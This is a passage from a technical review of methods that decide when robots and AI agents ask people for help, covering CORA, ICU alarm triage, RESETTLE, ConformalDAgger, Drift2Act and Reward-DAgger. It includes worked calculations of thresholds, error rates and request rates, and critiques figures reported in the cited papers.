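RCIP asked less often than KnowNo on every task at about the same success rate, but some of the figures are inconsistent. In the hallway task, success rose by 27 points with requests in 27% of runs, so help must have turned a failure into a success in every one of those runs. In the household task, success rose by 25 points with no requests, which the method cannot achieve because a robot left with one action takes the same action it would have taken without help. For sorting into three bins, Lidard and colleagues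 report requests at 93% of steps but in only 87% of runs, which is impossible if all runs are equally long. RCIP probably does ask less often than KnowNo at similar success rates, but the exact rates are unreliable.

RCIP did little to reduce people's workload on the real robots. The formula above gives minimum request rates of 17% and 35% for the two sorting tasks, but RCIP triggered requests in 87% and 85% of runs. Most of that excess comes from a score that separates right from wrong choices poorly. A better predictor helps more than a better threshold. In the hallway task, a predictor that was right in every run reduced requests to zero with the same error limit.

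### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a simpler method that limits the average of a loss, a number between 0 and 1 assigned to each case. Engineers can therefore count a serious error as 1 and a minor one as 0.1. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an agent that operates phone apps by tapping, typing and swiping. A separate model gives each proposed action a risk score s, and the agent carries out the action only if s is at or below a threshold τ. Otherwise another model decides whether to abort, reconsider or ask the user to confirm.

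Let ℓ be 1 if an action is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The loss is

L(τ) = ℓ if s ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

so it counts only the harmful actions that the agent carries out. From n calibration actions, CORA takes the largest τ for which

(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and the agent carries it out. If the calibration actions and the next action are exchangeable, the expected loss is at most α. When every calibration action is harmful, the rule is the same as ranking known failures.

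With 199 calibration actions and a 5% limit, conformal risk control lets τ rise until nine harmful actions lie at or below it. Learn then Test with 95% confidence would allow only four, even when testing a single candidate threshold. Conformal risk control is more permissive because its 5% limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. CORA also doesn't limit how often the agent interrupts the user.

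On 1,075 held-out actions with a 5% limit, CORA chose a threshold of 0.952. The agent carried out 90% of its proposed actions, and harmful actions it carried out made up 2.4% of the total. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it carried out 86%, and the harmful share was 0.6%. The other fixed thresholds that Feng and colleagues tried, up to 0.9, also stayed well within the limit, so calibration did not prevent a violation in this test. It allowed more harm in exchange for fewer interruptions, as the 5% limit permitted.

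### Errors overall and errors when acting alone

Feng and colleagues describe a limit of 1% as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Their formula actually limits harmful actions that the agent carries out as a share of all the actions it proposes. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and carries out 200 of them, of which 40 are harmful. The error rate is 4% overall, but 20% among the actions it took alone. The two rates are related by

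errors per action taken alone = errors per action overall / share of actions taken alone

An agent can therefore meet an overall limit by seldom acting. On Feng and colleagues' own benchmark of harmful phone tasks, the rate was 4.37% of all proposed actions and 5.34% of those the agent carried out. Only the first is within a 5% limit.

An operator needs the overall error rate to predict the total damage. The error rate among actions the agent takes without asking shows how far to trust it when it does not ask. KnowNo and RCIP limit the overall rate. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) measure the rate among actions taken without asking, which they call the overstep rate. They also measure an overask rate, the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot asks anyway. They point out that a low request rate is not always good, since a robot should ask when an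 instruction is ambiguous.

The error rate among actions an agent takes alone is harder to calibrate because a stricter threshold can raise it. If the agent takes 100 actions alone and four are harmful, the rate is 4%. If a lower threshold cuts these to 50 actions and three are harmful, the rate rises to 6%. The formula in *CORA* requires a loss that never falls as τ rises, so it does not apply to this rate. Learn then Test does not require this. Angelopoulos and colleagues use it to limit errors among the images that a classifier chooses to label, computing each p-value from those images only. A strict threshold leaves few images, so it may fail the test for lack of data even if its true error rate is low.

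### Ordinary tuning tested on hospital alarms

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) compares Learn then Test with the way engineers usually tune a threshold. It uses 5,037 recorded alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, of which 71% were false. A model estimates the probability that each alarm is genuine. If that probability is at or below a threshold, the system suppresses the alarm on its own, and staff handle the rest. The limit applies to the share of suppressed alarms that were genuine.

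Ordinary tuning picks the highest threshold whose observed error rate on the 1,555 calibration alarms is within the limit. Syed and Yasaei compared it with Learn then Test, run at 95% confidence, on the same 59 candidate thresholds. They repeated the comparison 15 times, using five splits of the data and three trained models for each split. They also tried the exact test without correcting for the number of candidates.

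| Limit | Method | Runs that gave a threshold | Within the limit on new alarms | False alarms suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Ordinary tuning | 13 of 15 | 6 of 13 | 37.0% |
| 2% | Learn then Test | 0 of 15 | none to check | 0% |
| 5% | Ordinary tuning | 15 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 82.8% |
| 5% | Test without correction | 14 of 15 | 11 of 14 | 71.7% |
| 5% | Learn then Test | 14 of 15 | 14 of 14 | 57.3% |
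| 10% | Ordinary tuning | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 91.3% |
| 10% | Learn then Test | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 88.9% |

The last column averages over all 15 runs and counts a run without a threshold as zero. Ordinary tuning exceeded the 5% limit in 10 of 15 runs. It sets the threshold as close to the limit as the calibration data allow, so a little bad luck can push the error rate over. Its average error rate was 5.4%, so the typical excess was modest. Learn then Test stayed within the limit every time it gave a threshold, but 14 overlapping runs on one dataset are too few to confirm a 95% confidence level.

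Staff answer more false alarms with the guarantee. Of 1,000 alarms, 710 would be false. At the 5% limit, staff would answer about 122 of these with ordinary tuning and about 303 with Learn then Test. At 10%, the difference is much smaller, with about 62 and 79.

Zhou and Wang found a similar weakness in simulations with 200 calibration cases. Ordinary tuning exceeded a 5% limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. The procedures with a guarantee never exceeded it, but at that limit they almost never let the system act alone.

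Syed and Yasaei attribute the failure at 2% mainly to a lack of data. They project that, with 59 candidates, it would take about 2,000 calibration alarms for every run to pass at 5%, and more than 8,000 at 2%. The number of candidates also matters. In a stricter version of the test, they chose the threshold on one half of the calibration data and checked it on the other. A list of 885 settings passed in one of 15 runs, and a list of 30 passed in seven. A list of three passed in only one, because it seldom contained a good threshold.

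The 885 settings combined the probability threshold with a second score for the quality of the heart recordings. When Syed and Yasaei raised the limit for this version from 5% to 10%, the number of genuine alarms it suppressed across the 15 runs rose from 105 to 690. Those 690 were 6.8% of the 10,138 suppressed alarms and 4.6% of all alarms, but 16% of the genuine ones. A hospital could meet a 10% limit on errors among suppressed alarms and still suppress about one genuine alarm in six. To limit the share of genuine alarms suppressed, it would have to calibrate on genuine alarms, just as engineers calibrate on failed runs to limit missed failures.

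## RESETTLE and ConformalDAgger: thresholds when conditions change

RESETTLE, released in October 2026, is a recovery system for robots whose policies generate actions from random numbers. It sets its disagreement threshold from the policy's training data and keeps it fixed when the lighting, camera position or scene layout changes. When disagreement is too high, RESETTLE calls an automatic recovery module and never asks a person for help. Its tests are still useful for planning human help because they show how one fixed threshold behaves under seven kinds of changed conditions.

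### Two proposals and one corrective step

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RESETTLE*, describe the following procedure:

1. At each decision, the policy generates two action sequences from the same observation and instruction but different random numbers.
2. The system measures the distance between the sequences, giving more weight to the earliest steps. For most of the robot arms it compares only where the hand would move, and ignores rotation and the gripper.
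3. If the distance exceeds the threshold at two decisions in a row, the system discards the policy's plans. It finds the most similar camera image in successful demonstrations of the same task and moves the robot one control step towards the position recorded there. A small network adjusts this movement to the current scene.
4. The policy resumes control with a new observation, and the count of high scores restarts at zero.

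The threshold is the 0.95 quantile of disagreement on the training data. Engineers can compute it without running the robot. Five training runs gave nearly the same distribution of scores as the full set. The second proposal added no measurable delay because the two proposals share most of their computation.

### Trigger rates under seven changes

The main test used a policy called QwenPI on 10,030 simulated cases, each with one kind of change. A run counted as triggered if the score exceeded the threshold twice in a row.

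| What changed | Runs that succeeded without recovery | Failed runs that triggered | Successful runs that triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.7% | 93.1% | 29.5% |
| Robot's starting pose | 61.0% | 95.4% | 25.4% |
| Wording of the instruction | 94.5% | 77.9% | 9.2% |
| Lighting | 98.0% | 91.7% | 12.3% |
| Background | 97.6% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Noise in the images | 86.2% | 99.1% | 42.8% |
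| Layout of objects | 79.1% | 91.6% | 12.8% |

Disagreement therefore caught 78% to 100% of failures and raised false alarms in 9% to 43% of successful runs. It separated failures from successes much better than a measure of how far the camera image was from the training data. That measure triggered in 15% to 29% of failed runs and 6% to 18% of successful ones.

QwenPI's high sensitivity did not carry over to other policies. With the same quantile and the same rule of two in a row, disagreement triggered in 42% to 75% of failed runs for FastWAM, 47% for LDA and 24% for SmolVLA. These rates include triggers that came too late. In one run, the robot dropped a bowl and the first trigger came after the arm had moved on.

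A second set of figures casts doubt on the exact rates. Runs with and without the recovery module proceed the same way until the first trigger, so about the same share of each should trigger at least once. For noisy images, the table implies that about 51% of runs would trigger, but the recovery module activated in only 8%. For changed starting poses, the table implies 53%, but the module activated in 85%. Chen and colleagues report the same threshold and rule for both sets of figures and do not explain the gap.

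### Which percentile worked best

Chen and colleagues also varied the quantile and measured how often QwenPI succeeded with automatic recovery.

| Threshold | All changes | Changed starting pose | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 80.2% | 61.0% | 86.2% |
| 0.85 quantile | 83.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| 0.90 quantile | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.95 quantile | 84.6% | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| 0.99 quantile | 83.6% | 76.2% | 89.6% |

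The best threshold depends on what has changed. A low threshold helped most when the robot started in an unusual pose, probably because the robot needed many small corrections. With noisy images, the two lowest thresholds did worse than no recovery, so needless corrections can turn successes into failures. The 0.95 quantile performed best overall on this mix of changes, leading 0.90 by about 70 runs in 10,030. An operator who expects mostly noisy images should choose a higher threshold.

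### When both proposals are wrong

No choice of quantile would help much with failures in which the two proposals agree. Chen and colleagues show seven runs that failed without a trigger. In one, the robot put butter down outside the basket. In another, it picked up the wrong object, and in a third, it pulled at a drawer with its hand badly aligned. In a fourth, it knocked a bowl out of position while placing a carton of cream, and the policy carried on with consistent plans.

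A policy that makes the same error every time produces no disagreement, as happens with ensembles whose members share a mistake. Chen and colleagues suggest adding signals for task progress, contact or the identity of the grasped object, which would require more sensing and computation.

### If the same trigger called a person

Suppose a system with similar trigger rates called a person at most once per run. If 15% of runs would fail, 90% of those trigger a request and 25% of successful runs do too, then 100 runs produce

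- 15 × 0.90 = 13.5 requests that are needed
- 85 × 0.25 = 21.25 requests that are false alarms

About 35% of runs lead to a request, and 39% of those requests are needed. With the costs from the first section, the requests cost about 70 and prevent failures that would cost 1,080. They would be worth making even if a failure cost only 7. But the staff must be able to answer them. If the fleet completes 100 runs an hour and each request takes two minutes, the requests require 70 minutes of work every hour, more than one person can do.

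RESETTLE can use a much more sensitive trigger because its interventions are small. The recovery module made 49,528 corrections in the 10,030 runs, about five per run, and each took 84 milliseconds to compute and lasted one control step. No person could work that way, so engineers who replaced the module with a person would have to combine repeated triggers into one request and probably require disagreement to last longer.

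### Why a training percentile loses its meaning

By definition, 5% of training scores exceed their 0.95 quantile. The RESETTLE runs averaged about 185 actions, or 23 decisions of eight actions each. If each decision had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, about 5% of runs would contain two high scores in a row. Among successful runs, the share was 9% to 43%. Correlation between neighbouring decisions may explain some of the excess, but the robot was also in states that the training data did not contain.

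A small change in the scores has a large effect on the request rate because the threshold sits in the tail of the distribution. Suppose training scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the threshold is fixed at their 0.95 quantile, which is 3.0. If a new camera position raises the mean to 2, about 22% of scores exceed the threshold. If engineers then retrain the policy and the mean drops to 0.5, only 0.25% do. The request rate differs by a factor of about 90 between these two cases.

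Conformal thresholds have the same weakness, because their guarantees require calibration runs and new runs to be exchangeable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes that would break such a guarantee in long use: a different environment, operators who behave differently, worn hardware and drifting sensors. It recommends adjusting or refitting the threshold.

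Interventions can break exchangeability even if nothing else changes. Suppose a robot spends 10% of its time in an awkward position near a drawer, where its scores are high. Once people start taking over as it approaches the drawer, it spends only 2% of its time there. A threshold recalculated from these supervised runs would be lower, so the robot would ask for help in positions that used to count as normal. People would then intervene in those positions too, and the distribution would shift again.

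Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, study this circular dependency in teams of robots that keep a safety margin for errors in their models. A wider margin changes the robots' paths, which changes the errors used to calculate the margin. They calculate M, the most an update can raise a score in otherwise identical circumstances. Raising the threshold from q to q + M then keeps the original limit on how often scores exceed it. With q = 0.40 and M = 0.15, the new threshold is 0.55.

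The addition, if applied to disagreement, would preserve a limit on false alarms but let more failures through. To preserve a limit on misses, engineers would instead have to subtract the largest possible fall in a failure's score. Both calculations require a bound on how strongly the robots respond to a change. Cherenson and Panagou derive this bound from assumptions about the robots' dynamics and algorithms, but those assumptions would be hard to verify for a large neural policy that acts on camera images.

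### ConformalDAgger's online rule

Another approach is to keep adjusting while the robot works. ASkDAgger does this with a correction that assumes scores drift in a straight line. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, introduced ConformalDAgger, which makes no assumption about how conditions change. It places an interval around each action the robot proposes and adjusts the interval's width whenever it sees what the expert would have done:

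1. The robot proposes an action a, and the interval runs from a − q to a + q. (The full method uses separate widths for the two sides and for each component of the action.)
2. If the interval is wider than a fixed threshold, the robot asks for help. The person may also step in without being asked.
3. If the expert acts, the system checks whether the expert's action lies inside the interval. It sets err to 1 if the action lies outside and to 0 if it lies inside.
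4. It updates the width with q ← q + γ(err − α), where α is the target error rate and γ the size of the adjustments.
5. If the expert does not act, q stays the same.

This update rule is called online quantile tracking. With α = 10% and γ = 1 cm, each error raises q by 0.9 cm and each correct interval lowers it by 0.1 cm. These changes cancel out when one interval in ten is wrong.

Suppose q is 2 cm, the robot asks for help when q exceeds 4 cm, and the expert suddenly starts acting 5 cm away from the robot's proposals. Three observed errors raise q to 2.9, 3.8 and then 4.7 cm, at which point the robot starts asking for help. A fourth error raises q to 5.6 cm, which is wide enough to include the expert's actions. q then hovers a little above 5 cm, and the robot keeps asking until retraining brings its proposals closer to the expert's actions.

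Unlike a disagreement score, the width depends only on past errors, not on the current observation. The robot therefore asks for help after recent errors even if the next state is easy, and it gets no warning of a dangerous state until someone has shown it an error. A disagreement score can react to an unfamiliar state immediately, but it cannot detect that the right action in a familiar state has changed.

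### Feedback that comes only sometimes

The standard rule needs to know the expert's action at every step, which would require constant supervision. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide the adjustment by p, the probability of feedback at that step:

q ← q + (γ/p)(err − α)

Gibbs and colleagues use the same weighting for errors found by random checks. In the example, if feedback arrives at one step in five, an observed error raises q by 4.5 cm and a correct interval lowers it by 0.5 cm.

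The division also addresses the selective labels problem, which arises because the robot always gets feedback when it asks (p = 1) but otherwise gets it only if the person steps in.

Engineers have to know p, and the proof requires that, given the robot's observation, feedback does not depend on whether the robot is wrong. But real supervisors often take over because the robot is wrong, so errors would be overrepresented in the feedback, the interval would grow too wide, and the robot would ask too often. Zhao and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by fixing the probability of unrequested feedback, usually at 20%. On the real robot, their interface prompted the operator at random.

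Dividing by a small p also makes the interval's width change abruptly. In the main simulation, a single observed error could widen the interval by up to 2.7 times the largest recent error. In a separate test on share prices, with one price in ten revealed, the rule with large adjustments produced much wider intervals with the correction than without it. Smaller adjustments kept the intervals narrower, but they respond more slowly to a change.

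### An expert who changes behaviour

Zhao and colleagues simulated a robot arm that carries a cup to the expert's preferred place. After four rounds of use and retraining, the expert's preferred place changed. With ConformalDAgger, the expert's share of the steps rose immediately from about 20% to about 60%. With EnsembleDAgger, it stayed near 30%, because the three policies trained on the old goal could still agree with each other. ConformalDAgger's policy then learned the new goal faster than EnsembleDAgger's.

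The error rate of ConformalDAgger's interval reached 40% when the goal changed and later settled near 20%. For EnsembleDAgger, with an interval of three standard deviations around the average action, the figures were 100% and 40%. ConformalDAgger adapted better, but its later error rate was still about twice the 10% target that Zhao and colleagues used in their other experiments.

The advantage depended on the kind of change. When the expert's goal moved in three smaller steps, ConformalDAgger triggered more requests for help than EnsembleDAgger only at the second step. When the expert stayed the same but the robot started from a new position, the two methods performed about equally well. The case for adjusting the interval is therefore stronger when people change how they want a task done than when the surroundings change.

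Zhao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that wipes a marker line off a whiteboard. It had learned from 50 demonstrations in which the person wiped in a straight line. When the person switched to a zigzag, ConformalDAgger asked for considerably more help than it had with straight wiping, while a version of EnsembleDAgger that compared three samples from one policy asked for only slightly more. After retraining on 25 runs, ConformalDAgger's policy produced a clearer zigzag than EnsembleDAgger's.

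### The threshold that does not adapt

ConformalDAgger adjusts the score, but engineers still choose the threshold by hand. Zhao and colleagues picked 0.06 for the simulation because it led to a few requests before the expert changed. An earlier version of the paper, *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), reports that a threshold of 0.03 made the robot ask at 70% to 80% of steps in the first round, before anything changed. ConformalDAgger adapted well with thresholds between 0.03 and 0.15. At 0.18 and above, it could fail to ask and depended on people stepping in unprompted.

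The rule does not include an intervention budget. An operator who can spare a person for 20% of the steps could find a threshold that produces that intervention rate in normal conditions, but the rate would hold only until the expert or the robot changed.

### A long-run average, not the next decision

If γ and p are constant, the guarantee for T steps is

|average error rate − α| ≤ (B/γ + 1/p)/T

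where B is the largest possible error. Gibbs and colleagues' limit for randomly checked decisions has the same form. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen to mislead the robot. It can hold only on average over the feedback that happens to arrive, however. If no feedback came for a long time, the interval would not move no matter how wrong the robot was.

With B = 10 cm, γ = 1 cm and p = 0.2, the limit is 15/T. Over 1,500 steps, the error rate is within one percentage point of the target. Over 200 steps, the maximum length of a round in the cup simulation, the difference can be up to 7.5 points, so a 10% target allows an error rate of up to 17.5%. ConformalDAgger resets the interval at the start of each round, which restarts the calculation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually work for limited periods, and rely on their experiments to show that the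 method is useful over such periods.

Even a perfect average is a poor guide to the next decision. A robot that is wrong for ten steps in a row and right for the next 90 meets a 10% error target, although the ten errors might cover an entire grasp. An interval that is infinitely wide nine times out of ten and empty the tenth would also meet the target, but it would give the robot no information about when to ask for help.

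An error here also means only that the expert's action fell outside the interval. The error may be harmless, and a run can fail without any such errors if the interval is wide. The guarantee therefore does not limit the number of missed failures or requests.

### Constant errors mean more requests

A rule that did hold missed failures constant would send people the most requests when conditions were worst. Suppose an operator allows two missed failures per 100 runs. If five runs would fail without help, the robot has to catch three, but if 40 would fail, it has to catch 38. Catching a larger share requires a lower threshold, which also adds false alarms.

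The table shows both effects for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for successes and 2 for failures. All figures are per 100 runs. The last column shows the alternative of holding requests at ten.

| Failures without help | Requests if misses stay at 2 | False alarms among them | Misses if requests stay at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 29 | 16 | 7 |
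| 40 | 60 | 22 | 30 |

When failures rise from five to 40, keeping the miss rate constant increases requests from seven to 60, while keeping the request rate constant increases missed failures from 1.5 to 30. The threshold has to go down to keep misses constant and up to keep requests constant, so no threshold can do both unless the score improves or the robot fails less often.

Like the San Francisco power cut, poor light can affect a whole fleet at once. Operators who want to limit missed failures need either extra staff for bad conditions or a rule for stopping some robots when there are more requests than staff can answer.

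### Acting on drift with a fixed budget

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, treat the response to changing conditions as a choice among actions with different costs. Their system, Drift2Act, supervises an image or text classifier instead of a robot. People can label at most 3,000 cases over the whole test, and each label arrives 50 steps after the system requests it. At each step, the system does the following:

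1. It compares recent inputs with early ones and estimates whether the inputs have changed, the right answers have changed, only one subgroup has changed, or nothing has.
2. It requests labels for a random sample of recent cases: eight in calm periods, 32 when there are signs of change and 64 when it cannot confirm that the error rate is acceptable.
3. It adds a margin to the error rate in the sample, which gives an upper bound on the true rate.
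4. If the bound is at most 20%, the classifier keeps working, perhaps with a cheap adjustment. If the bound is higher, the system hands cases to a fallback such as human review and schedules a return to an earlier version or a full retraining.

The system can retrain at most once every 800 steps and return to an earlier version at most once every 400. These waiting periods keep it from reacting to every fluctuation.

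Unlike ConformalDAgger's guarantee, which applies to a long-run average, this one applies to recent cases. With probability 1 − δ, the bound is correct for every recent window of 1,024 cases, as long as the sample is random. Because labels are delayed, the window ends 50 steps in the past, so the bound still does not cover the next decision.

Such a bound needs many labels. For n labels, the margin is at least

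√(ln(π²n²/(6δ))/(2n))

With δ = 5% and 64 labels, this is 30 percentage points, so the bound stays above 20% even if the sample contains no errors. Getting below 20% would take at least 173 error-free labels. The published algorithm samples at most 64 per check, so it would always hand over cases if it followed this formula. The results below must come from a different calculation or from pooling labels across checks. The reported costs are also hard to reconcile with the listed prices, because adapting the classifier is listed at one unit per step, but adapting it at every step of a long test cost only 58.

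With those reservations, the tests illustrate what a label budget buys. On tissue images from several hospitals, a system that only raised alarms spent 46 steps above the 20% error limit and took 210 steps to recover from a change. Drift2Act without the upper bound spent seven steps above the limit and took 98 to recover. The full system spent none and took 62. Lamaakal and colleagues then varied the budget:

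| Label budget | Steps above the error limit | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 86 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 72 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 62 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 55 |

The first 2,000 extra labels shortened recovery by 24 steps and the next 2,000 by only seven. Delay mattered about as much. With 3,000 labels, recovery took 54 steps when the labels arrived immediately and 78 when they were delayed by 100 steps.

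The label budget does not cover the cases that the system hands to people. Recovery counts as complete once the error rate on the cases the classifier still handles is back within the limit, so a system can recover partly by handling fewer cases. Lamaakal and colleagues acknowledge that this can increase human workload and may disproportionately affect cases from particular subgroups. An operator would need a separate budget for these handovers and a plan for when it runs out.

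## Two 2026 systems that ask without a disagreement threshold

The systems described so far mostly score the robot's proposed actions, so retraining the policy can change what a given score means. Two systems released in late 2026 ask for help without measuring disagreement. Reward-DAgger, released in October, scores what the robot's actions have achieved. A help-seeking policy for exploration robots, released in November, predicts what the robot would achieve both alone and with a person's help.

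### Progress as the score

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general reward model called Robometer to estimate task progress on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the camera images so far and the written instruction.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the model in *Robometer* on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. In a successful recording, the target progress value rises evenly to 1 at the end. Failed recordings have no obvious progress values, so the model learns from them by picking which of two videos shows an instruction carried out better. Some training videos run partly backwards to teach the model that progress can be lost.

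Reward-DAgger asks for help when progress drops or stalls. It measures the trend with Spearman's rank correlation between progress and time, which is 1 if progress always rises and −1 if it always falls. Two rules run side by side:

- The short window covers the last 75 estimates. It triggers a request if the correlation is below −0.9 and progress is at least 0.05 below its highest value in the window.
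- The long window covers the last 225 estimates. It triggers a request if the correlation is below 0.

The table applies both rules to windows shortened to five estimates.

| Progress estimates | Correlation | Drop | Short-window rule | Long-window rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.58, 0.55, 0.50, 0.41 | −1 | 0.19 | request | request |
| 0.600, 0.599, 0.598, 0.597, 0.596 | −1 | 0.004 | none | request |
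| 0.40, 0.42, 0.39, 0.41, 0.38 | −0.5 | 0.04 | none | request |
| 0.400, 0.401, 0.402, 0.403, 0.404 | 1 | 0 | none | none |

The last row shows a gap in the method. A robot never asks if its estimated progress keeps rising, however slowly, because a rank correlation ignores the size of a change.

These cutoffs are thresholds too, but they stay fixed when the policy changes. If training improves the policy, progress stalls less often and the robot makes fewer requests. ThriftyDAgger instead recomputes its threshold as a quantile, which would hold the request rate roughly constant.

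### Detecting failures in simulation

Li and colleagues compared Reward-DAgger with five other detectors on four tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of long simulated tasks. They recorded 200 runs per task, used 50 to train the detectors that needed training, and tested on the other 150.

The comparison included ThriftyDAgger, SAFE, FAIL-Detect's noise score and two detectors for diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise from random numbers. One of these, UCF, measures how much the directions of noise removal differ around the robot's current position. The other, *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024), adds noise to a proposed action and measures how badly the policy predicts that noise. The robot asks for help when this error stays above a quantile of the training-data errors for several steps in a row. Engineers recompute the quantile after every policy update.

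Reward-DAgger had the highest balanced accuracy on all four tasks, at least 0.96 on each. Li and colleagues chose settings separately for each task, so these scores are not results for the single fixed configuration. FAIL-Detect's noise score was competitive at some settings that gave early alarms.

On average, Reward-DAgger needed 18% to 22% of the maximum run length to reach a balanced accuracy of 0.80, and 30% to 45% to reach 0.95. The short window alone never reached 0.95 on three of the tasks, and the long window alone was usually slower than the two together.

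Accuracy over whole runs can mislead when failed runs last longer than successful ones. In the simulated runs studied in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), every failure lasted until the time limit, so run length alone separated failures from successes perfectly. A score that counted the time since the robot's hand last made a noticeable movement ranked a failed run above a successful one 98% of the time over whole runs, but only 64% of the time over the early part. Reward-DAgger's trigger times are therefore as important as its accuracy.

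The simulated tasks were also familiar to Robometer, whose training data included successful and failed runs from LIBERO-10.

### Settings from one task transfer poorly

Fixed settings save work only if they also suit tasks that engineers did not tune them on. Li and colleagues tested this by choosing the fastest settings whose accuracy on the source tasks was within a tolerance of the best accuracy.

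Settings chosen on one task transferred poorly to three others. Depending on the tolerance, average balanced accuracy was 1.6 to 7.7 percentage points lower than with settings chosen on the target task. At equal accuracy, alarms in the worst case came 22% to 53% later. Li and colleagues suggest that the choice partly reflected chance, because there were many candidate settings and runs from only one task.

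Settings chosen on three tasks did better on the fourth. With a tolerance of two points, they lost no accuracy on average, and alarms came 7% later. But when Li and colleagues tried these settings on a fifth task, one set lost 11 points. The final configuration, chosen on four tasks, lost 1.3 points on the fifth task and gained 0.4 on another. The choice of source tasks therefore matters even when there are several.

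### Four tasks on a real robot

Li and colleagues used the final configuration unchanged for all training with interventions. When Reward-DAgger triggered a request, an expert took over for the rest of the run, and Li and colleagues then retrained the policy with the expert's actions. In simulation, after three rounds of 3,000 expert steps each, Reward-DAgger's policy had the highest success rate on two tasks and was competitive on the other two. After every round, UCF, SAFE and FAIL-Detect's noise score each needed 50 new runs for recalibration, and SAFE and the noise score also needed retraining.

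On a real robot arm, the researchers were limited to 20 test runs per policy. They found calibration on so few runs highly unstable and left those three detectors out. One difficulty is the small number of successful runs. On the block-stacking task, the initial policy succeeded in 65% of runs, so 20 runs would provide about 13 successes, too few for a conformal limit on false alarms below about 7%. On the marker task, the initial policy succeeded in 20% of runs, so there would be about four successes and the lowest possible limit would be 20%.

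The table shows how often the policy succeeded alone, before training and after two rounds.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a block | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

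ThriftyDAgger did better on the bread task by one run out of 20. Diff-DAgger led 35% to 30% in the first round of the marker task but finished tied. Across all four tasks, Reward-DAgger's policies succeeded in 51 of 80 runs, Diff-DAgger's in 44 and ThriftyDAgger's in 42. Differences of seven or nine runs could easily be due to chance.

### Return on human effort

Li and colleagues also measured how well each system used the person's help:

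return on human effort = assisted success rate / (1 + share of runs with an intervention)

The assisted success rate counts runs that succeed with or without human help. Diff-DAgger scored slightly higher than Reward-DAgger in three of the twelve comparisons, including the final round of the basket task (0.773 against 0.769).

For 20 runs, each of those two scores can come from only one combination of counts. Reward-DAgger asked for help in six runs and all 20 succeeded, for a score of 1.00/1.30. Diff-DAgger asked in two runs and 17 succeeded, for a score of 0.85/1.10. The measure ranks Diff-DAgger first, even though, with the costs from the first section, its two requests and three remaining failures would cost 304, while Reward-DAgger's six requests would cost 12.

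The reason is that an extra intervention raises the score only if its chance of turning a failure into a success is greater than the current score. At a score of 0.77, a failure therefore counts only 1.3 times as much against the score as a request does. A team that never fails but needs a person in every run scores 0.5, less than a robot that works alone and fails in 40% of runs.

The measure also leaves out the length of an intervention, the delay when a person switches tasks, any damage a failure causes and the runs needed to recalibrate a detector. In Reward-DAgger's tests, an early request could occupy the expert for most of a run and a late one for only a few seconds, but both counted the same.

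In the real-robot tests, the assisted success rate was partly hypothetical. When the system requested help, a person judged whether the robot's situation was still recoverable, and recoverable runs counted as successes. This assumes that human help always succeeds when recovery is possible.

Scores with the same name can also use different formulas. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) divide the number of interventions by the number of time steps instead of runs. For six interventions in 20 runs of 200 steps, their formula would add 0.0015 to the denominator, while Li and colleagues' would add 0.3.

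On the basket task, Reward-DAgger's requests fell from 14 to 8 to 6 per 20 runs as the policy improved, with the same settings throughout. It caught every failure, but there were only five, three and two of them, so most requests were false alarms. It triggered in 18 of the 50 successful runs, although Li and colleagues say that it rarely triggers during successful behaviour.

### How general is the progress score?

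The basket task was the only real task without a close match in Robometer's training data. Another group's paper, *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), tested Robometer on six unfamiliar simulated tasks from VLABench. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Robometer caught 33% of failures, and 72% after training on successes and failures from those tasks. This suggests that a general progress model can still need data from the task at hand. The figures don't measure Reward-DAgger's two windows, because the paper's alarm rule compared progress with that of a typical successful run.

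Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 100 real runs in new scenes, using a single window. Averaged over seven tasks, it caught 77% of failures and did not flag 70% of successes. For towel folding, the figures were only 54% and 56%. They note that the model cannot detect contact forces or a weakening grip until the effect is visible.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also estimated progress from the internal activity of the π0.5 policy, using a linear formula fitted to successful demonstrations. This caught 64% of failures at the same false-alarm rate and took about 0.03 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 550 for Robometer. But because the formula depends on the policy's internal activity, engineers would probably have to refit it after retraining the policy. Robometer can monitor a new policy without access to its internals. On the real robot, Li and colleagues dealt with Robometer's delay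 by scoring every fourth step in the background.

### Asking after progress has stopped

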